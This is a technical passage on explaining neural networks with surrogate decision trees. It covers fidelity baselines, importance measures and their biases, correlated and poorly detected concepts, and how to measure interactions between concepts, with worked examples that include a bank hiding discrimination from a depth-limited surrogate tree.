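Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree, whether or not they are correct. In one of Craven and Shavlik's experiments, which involved classifying DNA sequences as promoters or non-promoters, the TREPAN tree was correct on 87.6% of the examples and agreed with the network on 85.7%. On some examples the tree was right and the network was wrong, which raised the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity.

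High fidelity means little if the network nearly always gives the same output. In this invented example, a network labels 1,000 test photographs. One surrogate is a single leaf that labels every photograph "dog", and the other is a tree with several splits.

| Network's output | Photographs | One-leaf tree agrees | Larger tree agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 900 | 900 | 890 |
| car | 100 | 0 | 50 |
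| all | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 940 (94%) |

The one-leaf tree reaches 90% fidelity without using any concept. The larger tree reaches 94%, so it removes only 40 of the 100 disagreements with the network that the single leaf leaves. It also matches the network on just half of the photographs that the network labels "car", which may be the ones the reader wants to understand. Anyone who reports fidelity should therefore also report the one-leaf tree's fidelity, as a majority baseline, and the fidelity for each class of network output.

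Bastani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting F1 scores for their classifiers instead of plain agreement. For "car", F1 combines the share of the tree's "car" labels that match the network's with the share of the network's "car" labels that the tree reproduces. The one-leaf tree gets an F1 of zero for "car", and the larger tree gets 0.63. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between tree and network to the variance of the network's outputs. A single leaf that always gives the network's average output scores zero, so R² has a built-in baseline.

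Chyung and colleagues' fidelity of 0.9134 easily passes the first test, since a single leaf would score about 25% if the network gave its four labels about equally often. They do not report fidelity by class, however, and a high average is possible even if the tree copies one class poorly. With four equally common labels, the tree could match the network perfectly on three of them and on only 65% of the photographs with the fourth. Fidelity can also vary between leaves. The small tree for the hundred cars and dogs has a fidelity of 95% overall but 80% at the leaf with neither wheel nor grass, so anyone who relies on that path should know the lower figure.

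Fidelity must be measured on images that CART did not use to grow the tree. Twenty yes/no concepts allow more than a million possible rows, and with a long concept list almost every image has a unique row. A tree without a size limit could therefore memorise nearly all the query images and approach 100% fidelity on them. Chyung and colleagues call their figure a validation accuracy, which suggests that they set some photographs aside, though they do not describe how.

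Measuring fidelity also requires enough test images, especially for outputs the network rarely produces. With 200 images, a measured fidelity of 91% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the network labels only 20 of those images "car" and the tree matches 10, the measured fidelity for cars is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

### Trees that people can use

A tree that copies the network a little less well may still be worth having if people understand it better. Mutahar and Miller tested this with TreeICE, which explains a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of 200 bird species. TreeICE finds its concepts by approximating the last block's activations A as a product

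A ≈ S × D

in which no number is negative. Each row of D is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and S contains the strength of each pattern at each position in each image. Averaging the strengths over positions gives one score per concept and image, and the tree splits on these scores. The concepts have no names. Each node shows the five images with the highest scores, with the relevant area marked, and the reader has to work out that they have, say, a yellow body in common. Because the scores are graded and come from a late layer, they may also leak information about the species.

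TreeICE modifies an earlier method, ICE, which uses the same concepts in a linear surrogate. Mutahar and Miller compared the two with 5 to 30 concepts and 4 to 14 species at a time, using ten groups of species for each setting. Average fidelity was 78.71% for the trees and 88.93% for the linear surrogates.

The linear surrogate had a considerable advantage over the tree because it takes its weights from the network and needs no training. ResNet-50 ends by averaging the last block's activations over positions and computing one weighted sum per class, and the linear surrogate does nearly the same with activations rebuilt from the concepts. The tree has to learn everything from examples, and the bird collection has only about 30 training images per species, or 300 for a tree with ten species. The linear surrogate did worse than the tree only when there were very few concepts. With five, its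 fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

For their user study, Mutahar and Miller recruited 102 people online and kept the 70 who completed the survey and spent at least ten minutes on it, 35 for each kind of surrogate. After three practice examples, each person saw six photographs, each with a surrogate for four species, and predicted which species the network would name. The correct answer was the network's output, even if the network was wrong. People with trees predicted 74.7% of the outputs correctly and people with linear surrogates 62.8%, while guessing would give 25%. The average difference was less than one of the six photographs each person saw. The p-value was 0.02 in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.045.

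People with trees were also more confident (3.9 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale) and took about as long. They rated the trees significantly better for satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not for understandability, completeness or trust. These results suggest that people can use a small tree at least as easily as a list of weights, and probably more easily. Bastani and colleagues found something similar with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. One question required the students to work out which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With a 31-node tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with a much shorter list of if-then rules.

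Neither study measured whether the trees show how the network actually reaches its outputs. In Mutahar and Miller's study, a tree would help people predict outputs whenever its concepts correlate with the features the network responds to, as grass correlates with fur in photographs of dogs on lawns. The study also had no group without an explanation, and some participants may simply have matched the bird to the example pictures.

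Bastani and colleagues also compared the answers implied by their tree with answers computed from the model. Some questions were about predictions and others about the effect of a change, such as whether a smoker's predicted diabetes risk would fall if the person stopped smoking. The tree's answers matched the model's on all four questions they could check, and the rule list's answers matched on three. This is better evidence than fidelity alone, although four questions are very few.

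### Close copies that miss what the network adds

People usually choose a neural network because it predicts better than a simple model, but a surrogate can match the network closely and still miss what makes it better. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows this with linear surrogates for networks that predict numbers. On medical insurance data, the network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs.

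A linear surrogate can capture only linear relationships, so anything nonlinear that the network learned is in the 8% of variation the surrogate fails to match. This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model. If the network's errors had no linear relation to the variables, the two linear models would be nearly the same. The gap of 0.11 probably comes from systematic errors in this network, which the surrogate copied.

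Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of roughly 0.65 both in that group and in the top 10%. But the surrogate predicted house prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the top group. Fidelity didn't reflect this reversal because it measures only how closely the surrogate matches the network.

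We can make a similar comparison for trees, which Eshbaugh did not test, from the accuracies that Craven and Shavlik report. They used an algorithm called ID2-of-3 to grow trees directly from the true labels, with the same kind of splits as TREPAN's. The last column gives the TREPAN tree's accuracy gain over the ID2-of-3 tree as a share of the network's gain.

| Task | Network | Tree from true labels | TREPAN tree | Fidelity | Advantage recovered |
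|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 73% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 16% |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 68% |

Some of these differences are based on only a few hundred examples, so the percentages are rough, but the protein-coding dataset has 20,000. On that dataset, the TREPAN tree agrees with the network on 92.4% of the DNA sequences and is barely more accurate than a tree trained without the network. Readers can learn little from the TREPAN tree about how the network recognises the sequences that trees trained without it get wrong.

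## Reading importance from splits, depth and order

Even a surrogate tree that copies the network perfectly may not settle which concept matters most, because different ways of measuring importance on a tree can disagree. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) gives an example with two concepts. A fictional bank uses a black-box model that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than ten coins a month (A) and is an elf (B), and refuses it otherwise. A is present in 50% of the inputs and B in 60%, independently of each other, so the model approves 30%.

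The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. A split on A separates the half without A, which the model always refuses, from the half with A, where it approves 60%. The weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. A split on B gives a weighted impurity of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. CART therefore puts A at the root and B below it, on the branch where A is present, and the tree has a fidelity of 100%. A tree with B at the root and A below it would give exactly the same outputs.

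### Five ways to measure importance

The simplest measure is presence, which is whether the tree splits on the concept at all. Both A and B are present. Presence shows only that the concept was the best available split at some node. A concept can be absent because the tree is too small or because the concept matters only in combination with another, and it can also be present by luck. If a full tree of depth 5 chose each of its 31 splits at random from 200 useless concepts, any given concept would have a 14% chance of appearing.

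First-split depth is the level nearest the root at which the tree splits on a concept, and it measures how early the tree can test an input on that concept. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2010), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection for Survival Data*, call it minimal depth and use it to select predictive variables in random forests. They observed that variables with splits near the root tend to have a strong effect on a forest's accuracy. An input sent down the wrong branch at the root ends up far from its proper leaf, while an error lower down does less damage. They acknowledge that a useless variable can sometimes get a high split by chance, but argue that this is rare in a large forest and that averaging over the trees makes it harmless. A single surrogate tree has no such protection. Depth also cannot rank concepts the tree never splits on, and with 200 concepts and at most 31 splits,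 there are at least 169 of these.

Another measure of a concept's importance is the share of inputs whose path includes a split on it. In the tree with A at the root, this share is 100% for A and 50% for B, because only the inputs with A present reach the split on B.

Impurity decrease measures how much of the sorting takes place at a concept's splits. For each split on the concept, we multiply the drop in impurity at that node by the share of inputs that reach it, and then add up the results:

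impurity decrease = Σ (share of inputs reaching the node) × (drop in impurity at the node)

The root split on A lowers the impurity from 0.42 to 0.24, so A gets a credit of 0.18. The split on B applies to half of the inputs and lowers their impurity from 0.48 to zero, so B gets 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. If B is at the root instead, B gets 0.12 and A gets 0.30. Wilhelm and Zweig give the impurities but not the credits, which are calculated from them here.

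The last measure is the loss of fidelity after shuffling, which indicates how much the tree's outputs depend on the concept. We shuffle the concept's values among the test inputs, run the tree again and compare its outputs with the network's original ones. Shuffling A changes the tree's output only if B is present (60% of inputs) and A's value changes (half the time), so fidelity drops by 30 percentage points. For B, the drop is 24 points, because A is present in 50% of inputs and B's value changes 48% of the time.

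| Measure | A at the root: A | A at the root: B | B at the root: A | B at the root: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First-split depth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of inputs decided | 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Impurity decrease | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Loss of fidelity after shuffling | 30 points | 24 points | 30 points | 24 points |

In the tree that CART grows, A ranks first by depth and B ranks first by impurity decrease. Both rankings are reversed in the other tree, although the two trees give the same output for every input. Such conflicts between measures are normal. *ggRandomForests* (2015), a guide to a software package for random forests, notes that depth and shuffling use different criteria, so their rankings should differ somewhat.

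Shuffling gives the same result for both trees because it depends only on their outputs. That makes it the best of the five for comparing concepts within a tree. But the result varies between random shuffles, so the shuffle should be repeated several times. The loss is an importance score, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that such scores do not show whether a higher value of a variable raises or lowers the prediction. Finally, shuffling a column of the table affects only the tree, because the network is not run again on changed inputs.

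### Why the rarest condition comes first

CART chose A because a high salary is rarer than being an elf. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that this holds for any number of independent conditions, as long as the model approves an input only if it meets all of them.

Let p_j be the share of inputs that meet condition j, and let P be the share that meet them all, which is the product of all the p_j. Suppose that CART splits the root on condition j. The model refuses every input that fails the condition, so that group has an impurity of zero. Among the inputs that meet it, the model approves a share P/p_j. For two classes, Gini impurity equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one class, so the weighted impurity after the split is

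p_j × 2(P/p_j)(1 − P/p_j) = 2P − 2P²/p_j

P is the same for every condition, so this number is lowest for the condition with the smallest p_j. For A, it is 0.6 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.24, and for B, it is 0.6 − 0.18/0.6 = 0.30, as before.

Only the inputs that meet the first condition need another split. Since the conditions are independent, each remaining condition holds for the same share of these inputs as of the whole query set, so the same argument applies to the next split. The tree therefore tests the conditions from the rarest favourable value to the most common. If the conditions are not independent, CART picks the condition whose favourable value is rarest among the inputs that reach each node.

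The order thus depends on the query set as well as the model. If 70% of the applicants in the query set had a high salary, B would be at the root, even though the bank's rule would be the same. Likewise, if a network labels an image "car" only when it detects both a wheel and a windscreen, the root of its concept tree could be "wheel" for one collection of photographs and "windscreen" for another.

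Wilhelm and Zweig consider all the conditions equally important, since failing any one of them is enough for a refusal. Shuffling gives slightly more importance to a condition that about half of the inputs meet than to one that nearly all of them meet, because the first changes more often when shuffled. Which view is right depends on whether "important" means necessary for approval or responsible for many of the differences between applicants.

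### Pushing a discriminating split to the lowest level

Wilhelm and Zweig asked whether a bank could exploit this order. Suppose a regulator requires the bank to publish a surrogate tree and limits its depth so that customers can read it. The bank refuses every ogre and wants to keep the split on species as low in the tree as possible.

If the bank chooses the query set, it can simply include more elves, which makes being an elf the most common favourable value. If the regulator fixes the query set, the bank can adjust its lending rule instead. Let x be the share of ogres, and let there be k conditions, including the one on species. The split on species comes last if every other condition is rarer than being an elf, so each of the other shares must be below 1 − x. The share of applicants the bank can approve is then at most

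(1 − x)^k

With 20% ogres and five conditions, the limit is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A bank that wants to approve a smaller share of applicants than that can arrange its conditions in many ways.

For example, suppose applicants meet each of the other four conditions 75% of the time. The bank approves 0.75⁴ × 0.8, or 25%, of applicants, and the split on species is at the fifth level. If the regulator allows only four levels, the tree does not mention species. The applicants who meet the other four conditions end at a leaf labelled "approve", and the tree is wrong only about the ogres among them, who make up 6.3% of all applicants and whom the bank refuses, as it does every ogre. The regulator would see a tree with a fidelity of 93.7% and no sign of discrimination.

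A five-level tree would include the split on species, but a reader who judges importance by depth would rank it last. Impurity decrease would be less misleading here, because species gets 0.10 of the total of 0.38, tied for the highest with the condition just above it. Shuffling species would lower fidelity by about 10 points, close to the 13 for each of the other conditions. Neither measure helps if the depth limit removes the split.

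Wilhelm and Zweig acknowledge that the regulator could easily find discrimination this blatant by counting approvals for each group, since there would be none for ogres. They therefore also consider a milder case. Half of the applicants are elves, and salaries are low, medium or high, independently of species. The bank refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high one, and approves those with a medium salary only if they are elves. They show that up to half of all applicants can have a medium salary before species becomes the root. If a quarter have a low salary, half a medium one and a quarter a high one, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres, but CART still splits on salary first.

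These proofs cover simple rules and independent conditions, and Wilhelm and Zweig did not test their result on a real model. They expect similar regularities in more complex cases but leave that to further research. The problem can arise without malice, because anyone who collects photographs for a query set also determines how common each concept is, usually without considering how this affects the order of the splits.

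### When impurity decrease has a clear meaning

The credits for A and B changed with the order of the splits because neither concept has an effect without the other. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) works out when credits do not depend on the order of the splits. Its results are for numerical outputs, where a group's impurity is the variance of its outputs.

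In any tree, the drops in impurity between the root and the leaves add up, so the credits of all the variables sum to the impurity at the root minus the impurity that remains in the leaves. For numerical outputs, this sum divided by the variance at the root is the tree's R². If a surrogate for a network's logits has an R² of 0.6 on the images used to grow it, its credits divide 60% of the variation in the logits among the concepts and leave the other 40% unassigned.

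How the tree divides the sum is harder to interpret. Scornet proves that each variable's credit approaches a definite value if

- the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, plus random noise
- the variables are independent
- the tree is deep enough to capture the effects but stops well before its leaves hold single examples
- there is enough data.

The credit is then the variance that the variable's own effect produces. For a yes/no concept that adds w to the logit and is present in a share p of the inputs, this is w²p(1 − p). Scornet proves this for continuous variables, but we can check it by hand for two yes/no concepts. Suppose A adds 3 to a logit and B adds 2, and they are as common as before. A gets a credit of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and B gets 4 × 0.24 = 0.96, whichever is at the root. This is one reason to fit a surrogate to the logits where possible, since effects that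 add up in the logits may not add up in the labels. Scornet notes that his main result has no direct equivalent for classification.

Even under these conditions, the credit depends on how common a concept is. A concept that adds 3 to the logit but appears in only 2% of images gets a credit of 0.18, less than a fifth of B's. In the images where it does appear, though, it affects the logit more than B does.

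Scornet then considers effects that multiply, the numerical counterpart of "A and B". When two variables have identical roles, the tree can split on either one first, and the one it splits on second gets more credit, in a ratio of 5 to 4 over the first two levels. He concludes that when variables interact, the largest drops need not be at the top, so counting how often a variable appears in the first levels is an inaccurate measure of its importance. He advises averaging the credits over many shallow trees that choose their splits from random subsets of the variables. For "A and B", averaging over the two possible orders gives 0.24 for A and 0.18 for B, and these values at least no longer depend on which concept came first.

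Scornet's warning about fully grown trees also applies to surrogates, even though a network always gives the same output for the same image. Two images with identical concept values can have different logits because the network also responds to features outside the concept list. The tree has no data on those features, so the differences they cause act as noise. A fully grown tree splits on chance patterns in that noise, which inflates the importance of whichever concepts it happens to use. Scornet's rule is never to take impurity decrease from a fully grown tree. It also helps to calculate the decreases on images not used to grow the tree, an approach he cites from other researchers.

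### Correlated concepts

Concepts in photographs are rarely independent. Suppose the list for the bank's model includes a third concept, C, which agrees with A for 98% of inputs. CART still puts A at the root and B below it. The leaves are then pure, so C gets no split and no credit, and shuffling it does not reduce fidelity. If we delete A from the list, C moves to the root and fidelity falls only from 100% to 98.8%. A reader of the original tree would think C is irrelevant, even though it can replace A almost perfectly.

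With real data, small differences in the query set can decide which of two such concepts gets the split. In one of Scornet's models, the output is the sum of two correlated variables and a third, independent one. Valid trees all give the correlated pair the same total credit, but they can divide it differently. His formulas imply that at a correlation of about 0.94, one valid tree gives the first variable 98% of the pair's credit and another gives it 2%.

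Correlation can also move a concept up the tree. In the same model, the independent variable is chosen for the root split only if its coefficient is more than twice as large as those of the other two. A split on one of the correlated variables also largely sorts the inputs by the other, so it benefits from both effects. If the two effects are in opposite directions, correlation makes a split on either variable less useful.

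Shuffling can also mislead when concepts are correlated. Shuffling A in the bank's tree lowers fidelity by 30 points, even though C could replace nearly all of the lost information. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that forests favour correlated variables when choosing splits and that ordinary shuffling further inflates their importance. They proposed conditional shuffling, which exchanges values only between inputs with similar values of the correlated variables. In the bank's tree, exchanging values of A only between inputs with the same value of C changes few values and lowers fidelity by about 2.4 points.

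Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 30 points reflect how heavily the tree's outputs depend on A, while the 2.4 reflects how little A adds to what C already provides. A simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, likewise concludes that whether the higher scores of correlated predictors count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, high scores for a group of correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant responsible.

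*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It suggests telling a regulator that such variables are tied and that "forcing a ranking would be arbitrary and potentially misleading." For a concept tree, this would mean reporting A and C as tied, even though the tree splits on only one of them.

Grouping correlated variables before growing the tree avoids some of these arbitrary choices. In Concept Tree, Renard and colleagues grouped economic indicators either by the eight categories in the data's documentation, such as "labour market" and "housing", or so that every pair in a group had a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value.

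They compared the result with an ordinary TREPAN surrogate for a random forest that predicts whether unemployment will rise. They coloured the variable names in the TREPAN diagram by group, and eight of the nine indicators in the top three nodes were about the labour market. One node used civilian employment and its neighbour used the total number of non-farm employees, which are so highly correlated that they are practically interchangeable. The tree with expert groups had "labour market" at its root.

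Grouping did not clearly help or harm fidelity. With up to three conditions per split, the grouped trees agreed with the forest on 75% and 76% of test cases, while TREPAN agreed on 72%. With one condition per split, the grouped trees scored 65% and 71%, while TREPAN scored 74%. Most of these differences are within the variation between test runs, and all the scores are too low to support firm conclusions about the forest. The claim that the grouped trees are easier to understand is based on the judgement of economic experts, with no user study.

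The same remedy should work for visual concepts. We could put "wheel", "tyre" and "hubcap" in one group, add up their credits and shuffle their columns together. Scornet's results give this some support, since they show that a group's total credit is well defined if the group is independent of the other variables and its effect simply adds to theirs. Grouping tells us that something about wheels matters, but not which part. We couldn't have learned that from the query set anyway if the three concepts nearly always appear together.

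### Concepts with many split points

CART keeps the best cut it finds, so a column that offers more cuts is more likely to look useful by chance. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) explains this with unordered categories. Two categories allow only one cut, while four can be divided into two groups in seven ways. If each cut had a 5% chance of looking good by accident and the cuts were independent, at least one of the seven would look good about 30% of the time. The cuts overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above the 5% for a single cut.

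They tested the effect with 120 simulated cases and five variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Even when no variable was related to the outcome, impurity decrease strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories. These variables also tended to be closer to the root, so first-split depth has the same bias.

In the next simulations, only the two-category variable was informative, with an outcome probability of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity decrease still failed to identify it. Shuffling ranked it first in 93% of simulations, but in only 19% when the probabilities were 45% and 55%, which is no better than picking one of the five variables at random. With forests that choose their splits by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, these figures rose to 99% and 37%.

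In a tree over yes/no concepts, every column offers exactly one cut, so this bias disappears. It returns if some columns contain graded scores. A detector that gives 1,000 images 1,000 different probabilities offers 999 cuts, so it will tend to get more and higher splits than the yes/no columns. Leakage through those scores makes this worse. Using the same format for every concept is therefore safest.

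According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), impurity decrease also favours variables whose categories are about equally common, a related bias that can affect even yes/no columns. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a corrected version for forests that removes both biases and is almost as fast to compute. For a single surrogate tree, a simple check is to add a shuffled copy of every column before growing the tree. The copies contain no information about the network, so if a concept ranks no higher than they do, its rank is not evidence that it matters.

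### Detectors with unequal accuracy

Every measure so far depends on the detectors' outputs, so a concept with a poor detector can rank below one that the network does not use. Suppose that a network labels a photograph "car" if and only if it contains a wheel (W), and that half of the photographs contain one. The detector for W is right 90% of the time. Another concept, D, is the presence of a road, which agrees with W in 95% of the photographs. Roads are easy to recognise, and D's detector is right 99% of the time.

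The answer from D's detector matches the presence of a wheel in two situations. Either the road and the wheel agree and the detector is right, or they disagree and the detector is wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of matches is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

D's column therefore predicts the network's output in 94.1% of photographs, and W's column in 90%. If errors are equally common in both directions, a split on D lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.11, while a split on W lowers it only to 0.18, so CART puts "road" at the root even though roads have no effect on this network.

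The tree could still split on W lower down, but the split would not change any label. Among the photographs where the detectors return "road" and "no wheel", 64% contain a wheel that the wheel detector missed, so "car" is still the best label. Pruning by the number of disagreements therefore removes the split, leaving a tree with one split, on "road", and a fidelity of 94.1%. Presence, depth, share of inputs decided, impurity decrease and shuffling all give "road" as the only concept that matters. More photographs would not help, since the tree is already the best one for these columns.

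At these detector accuracies, the tree would still put D at the root if D agreed with W less often, as long as they agreed more than 91% of the time. If W's detector is right only 84.4% of the time, the average for Chyung and colleagues' best layer, the threshold falls to about 85%. Their most accurate detectors were for colours, so a concept tree may well favour colours over objects only because colours are easier to detect.

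A published concept tree should therefore give each detector's accuracy on the query images next to the concept's name. If a concept near the root has a much better detector than a plausible rival, labelling a few hundred query images by hand for both concepts is worth the effort. In a sample of 200, the true presence of a wheel would match the network's output every time, and that of a road about 190 times.

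## Reading interactions between concepts

In the tree of cars and dogs, "grass" is directly below "wheel", which is customarily read as an interaction between the two concepts. But the tree is equally consistent with a network that starts from 1, adds 3 for a wheel and subtracts 2 for grass. Grass lowers that total by 2 with or without a wheel, and its effect depends on the wheel only once the network turns the total into a label. A claim that two concepts interact is therefore incomplete without the output it refers to, and it needs better evidence than their positions in the tree.

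### The interaction contrast

To measure an interaction, we compare the effect of one concept at each value of the other. For two yes/no concepts A and B, let f(1,0) be the output when A is present and B is absent, and so on. The effect of A is f(1,1) − f(0,1) when B is present and f(1,0) − f(0,0) when B is absent. The difference between these two effects is the interaction contrast:

contrast = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

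Starting from the effect of B gives the same formula. The contrast is zero when the two effects simply add.

We can test the rule "one below the other means they interact" on three functions where we know the answer. Suppose concepts A and B are independent and each is present in half of the inputs.

| Output | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Contrast | What CART does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
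| 2A + B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | splits on A, then on B on both sides |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | splits on one, then on the other on one side only |
| exactly one of A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | finds no useful split at the root |

For 2A + B, the variance at the root is 1.25. A split on A removes 1 of this and a split on B removes 0.25, so A goes to the root. Each side still has a variance of 0.25, so the tree splits both on B, and B raises the output by 1 each time. The rule is wrong here, because B is directly below A but the two do not interact.

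For "A and B", every input without A has the output 0, so a tree that splits on A first has nothing left to split on that side. B changes the output by 1 when A is present and has no effect when A is absent. The rule is right, but the evidence for the interaction is this difference in B's effect, not B's position below A.

### When neither concept helps alone

The function "exactly one of A, B", or XOR, outputs 1 for half of all inputs, and also for half of the inputs with A and half of those without A. A split on A therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, as does a split on B. Yet after a split on either one, a split on the other separates the outputs perfectly. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that this function is itself a tree of depth 2. However, CART cannot find that tree by choosing one split at a time.

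If CART requires a minimum gain, it stops at the root and returns a single leaf with a fidelity of about 50%. If it has to split anyway, *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that the first split is effectively random. If the table contains other concepts, one of them will usually look slightly better than A and B by chance. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives a theorem in which the greedy algorithm splits on such a noise variable at the root.

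The problem gets worse as the concept list grows. Suppose there are 200 independent concepts, each present in half of the images. A path of depth 5 can reveal the interaction only if one of its first four splits happens to be on A or B, which makes the other the best next split. This has about a 4% chance of happening. More data hardly helps. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that the number of inputs a greedy tree needs for this function grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 200 variables, its formula implies that a greedy tree trained on fewer than about 200 trillion inputs leaves at least half of the variance unexplained on average.

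A search that looks two levels ahead finds the interaction, and so should programs like SPLIT that search the upper levels thoroughly. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) describes Interaction Forests, which can split on two variables at once. We could also add a column for each pair of concepts, but 200 concepts make 19,900 pairs. *Issues in random-forest modeling* (2026) warns that such columns also distort the plots people use to read a variable's effect from a forest.

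The same post calls a perfect case of this kind very unlikely, which seems right for concepts in photographs. The failure depends on each concept being present in half of the inputs, and most concepts are much rarer. If A and B are each present in 10% of images, the output is 1 for 90% of the images with A and 10% of those without it, so CART splits on A immediately. The tree is then likely to make a different mistake. Among 1,000 images, only about 10 contain both concepts, so a tree with a minimum leaf size of 20 cannot give those images their own leaf. It will show "at least one of A, B" (a contrast of −1) instead of "exactly one" (a contrast of −2).

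### The same network on three output scales

Suppose a two-class network computes the logit 4A + 4B − 6 for "car". It converts the logit to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), and outputs the label "car" (counted as 1) if the probability is above one half.

| A | B | Logit | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
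| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Contrast | | 0 | 0.645 | 1 |

Each concept adds 4 to the logit regardless of the other, but the network's label is positive exactly when both A and B are present. A correct tree for the logits therefore splits on the second concept in both branches, with the same effect in each, while a correct tree for the labels splits on it in only one branch.

Even the sign of the contrast can depend on the constant the network subtracts, which is unrelated to how the concepts combine. If the network subtracts 2 instead of 6, the contrast is still zero on the logits, but it becomes −0.645 on the probabilities and −1 on the labels. The labels now follow "A or B" because one concept is enough to reach the threshold.

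To learn how the network combines evidence, it is better to fit the tree to the logits than to the labels. Each logit is a weighted sum of the preceding activations, so an interaction on the logits must come from an earlier layer rather than the final threshold. With several classes, it is safer to fit the difference between two logits, such as "car" minus "dog", because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The labels are the right output to fit if the question is about decisions, as when a regulator asks whether a bank's salary rule affects only some applicants. Anyone who reports an interaction should say which output it concerns.

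### Why real trees nearly always suggest interactions

In a letter to a bioinformatics journal, Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, objected that writers on random forests use "interaction", "correlation" and "conditional dependence" inconsistently. They define an interaction as a departure from an additive model. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the model is

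logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

and the variables interact if β₃ is not zero. For two yes/no variables, β₃ is exactly the interaction contrast on the logits.

Their example is the diagnosis of an unborn child's health. Good ultrasound equipment helps only if the staff can use it, so equipment and training interact. Trained staff and clean floors are correlated because both reflect a hospital's standards, but they do not interact, since the effect of training does not depend on the floors. Correlation can also make an interaction impossible to measure. A hospital is unlikely to buy expensive equipment that nobody can operate, so the data may lack one of the four combinations of equipment and training. Similarly, if no photograph shows a hubcap without a wheel, the contrast between "hubcap" and "wheel" has no value for that combination, however high the tree's fidelity.

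Boulesteix and colleagues then describe an ideal tree. If two variables have only separate effects, the tree splits on the first and then on the second in both branches, with the same effect in each. Any other pattern suggests an interaction: the branches split on different variables, only one branch splits, or both split on the same variable with different effects. In real data, random variation almost always produces one of these patterns, so nearly every tree appears to contain interactions. Boulesteix and colleagues knew of no standard way to tell real interactions from chance by inspecting the trees of a forest.

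The minimum leaf size can also cause false interactions in concept trees. Suppose a logit is 6A + B, with A in 30 of 1,000 images and B in half. CART splits on A first because its effect is large. With a minimum leaf size of 20, it cannot divide the 30 images with A into two groups, so it splits on B only among the images without A. The tree has the same shape as it would for an interaction, although the contrast is zero.

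Detector errors can also create a large contrast. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image contains a wheel and 0 otherwise, and 10% of images contain a wheel. The list includes both "wheel" and "tyre", which always occur together in these images. Each detector is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The network's output is then 1 for 90% of the images where both detectors output "yes", for 10% of those where only one does, and for 0.1% of those where neither does. The contrast is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.70. A reader would conclude that the network looks for a wheel in combination with a tyre, but the second detector only helps to correct the errors of the first.

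### From the tree to the network's own outputs

A claimed interaction should therefore go through three checks, each testing the network more directly than the last. The tree of cars and dogs can serve as an example.

The first step in reading an interaction is to check whether the lower concept has the same effect in both subtrees under the upper split. If the concept appears in only one subtree, the reason for its absence from the other matters. In the example, the stopping rule prevented a split on grass among the photographs with a wheel, so the tree doesn't show whether grass has a small effect there or none.

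We next compute the contrast from the leaf values. The share of photographs that the network labels "car" is 0.95 in the leaf with a wheel, 0 in the leaf with grass and no wheel, and 0.80 in the leaf with neither. The first leaf applies with or without grass, so it supplies two of the four values, and the contrast is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0 + 0.80 = 0.80. In a larger tree, the two concepts may appear on several branches. For each of the four combinations, we can then set the two concepts to those values in every row of the query set, leave the other concepts as they are, run the tree, and average its outputs.

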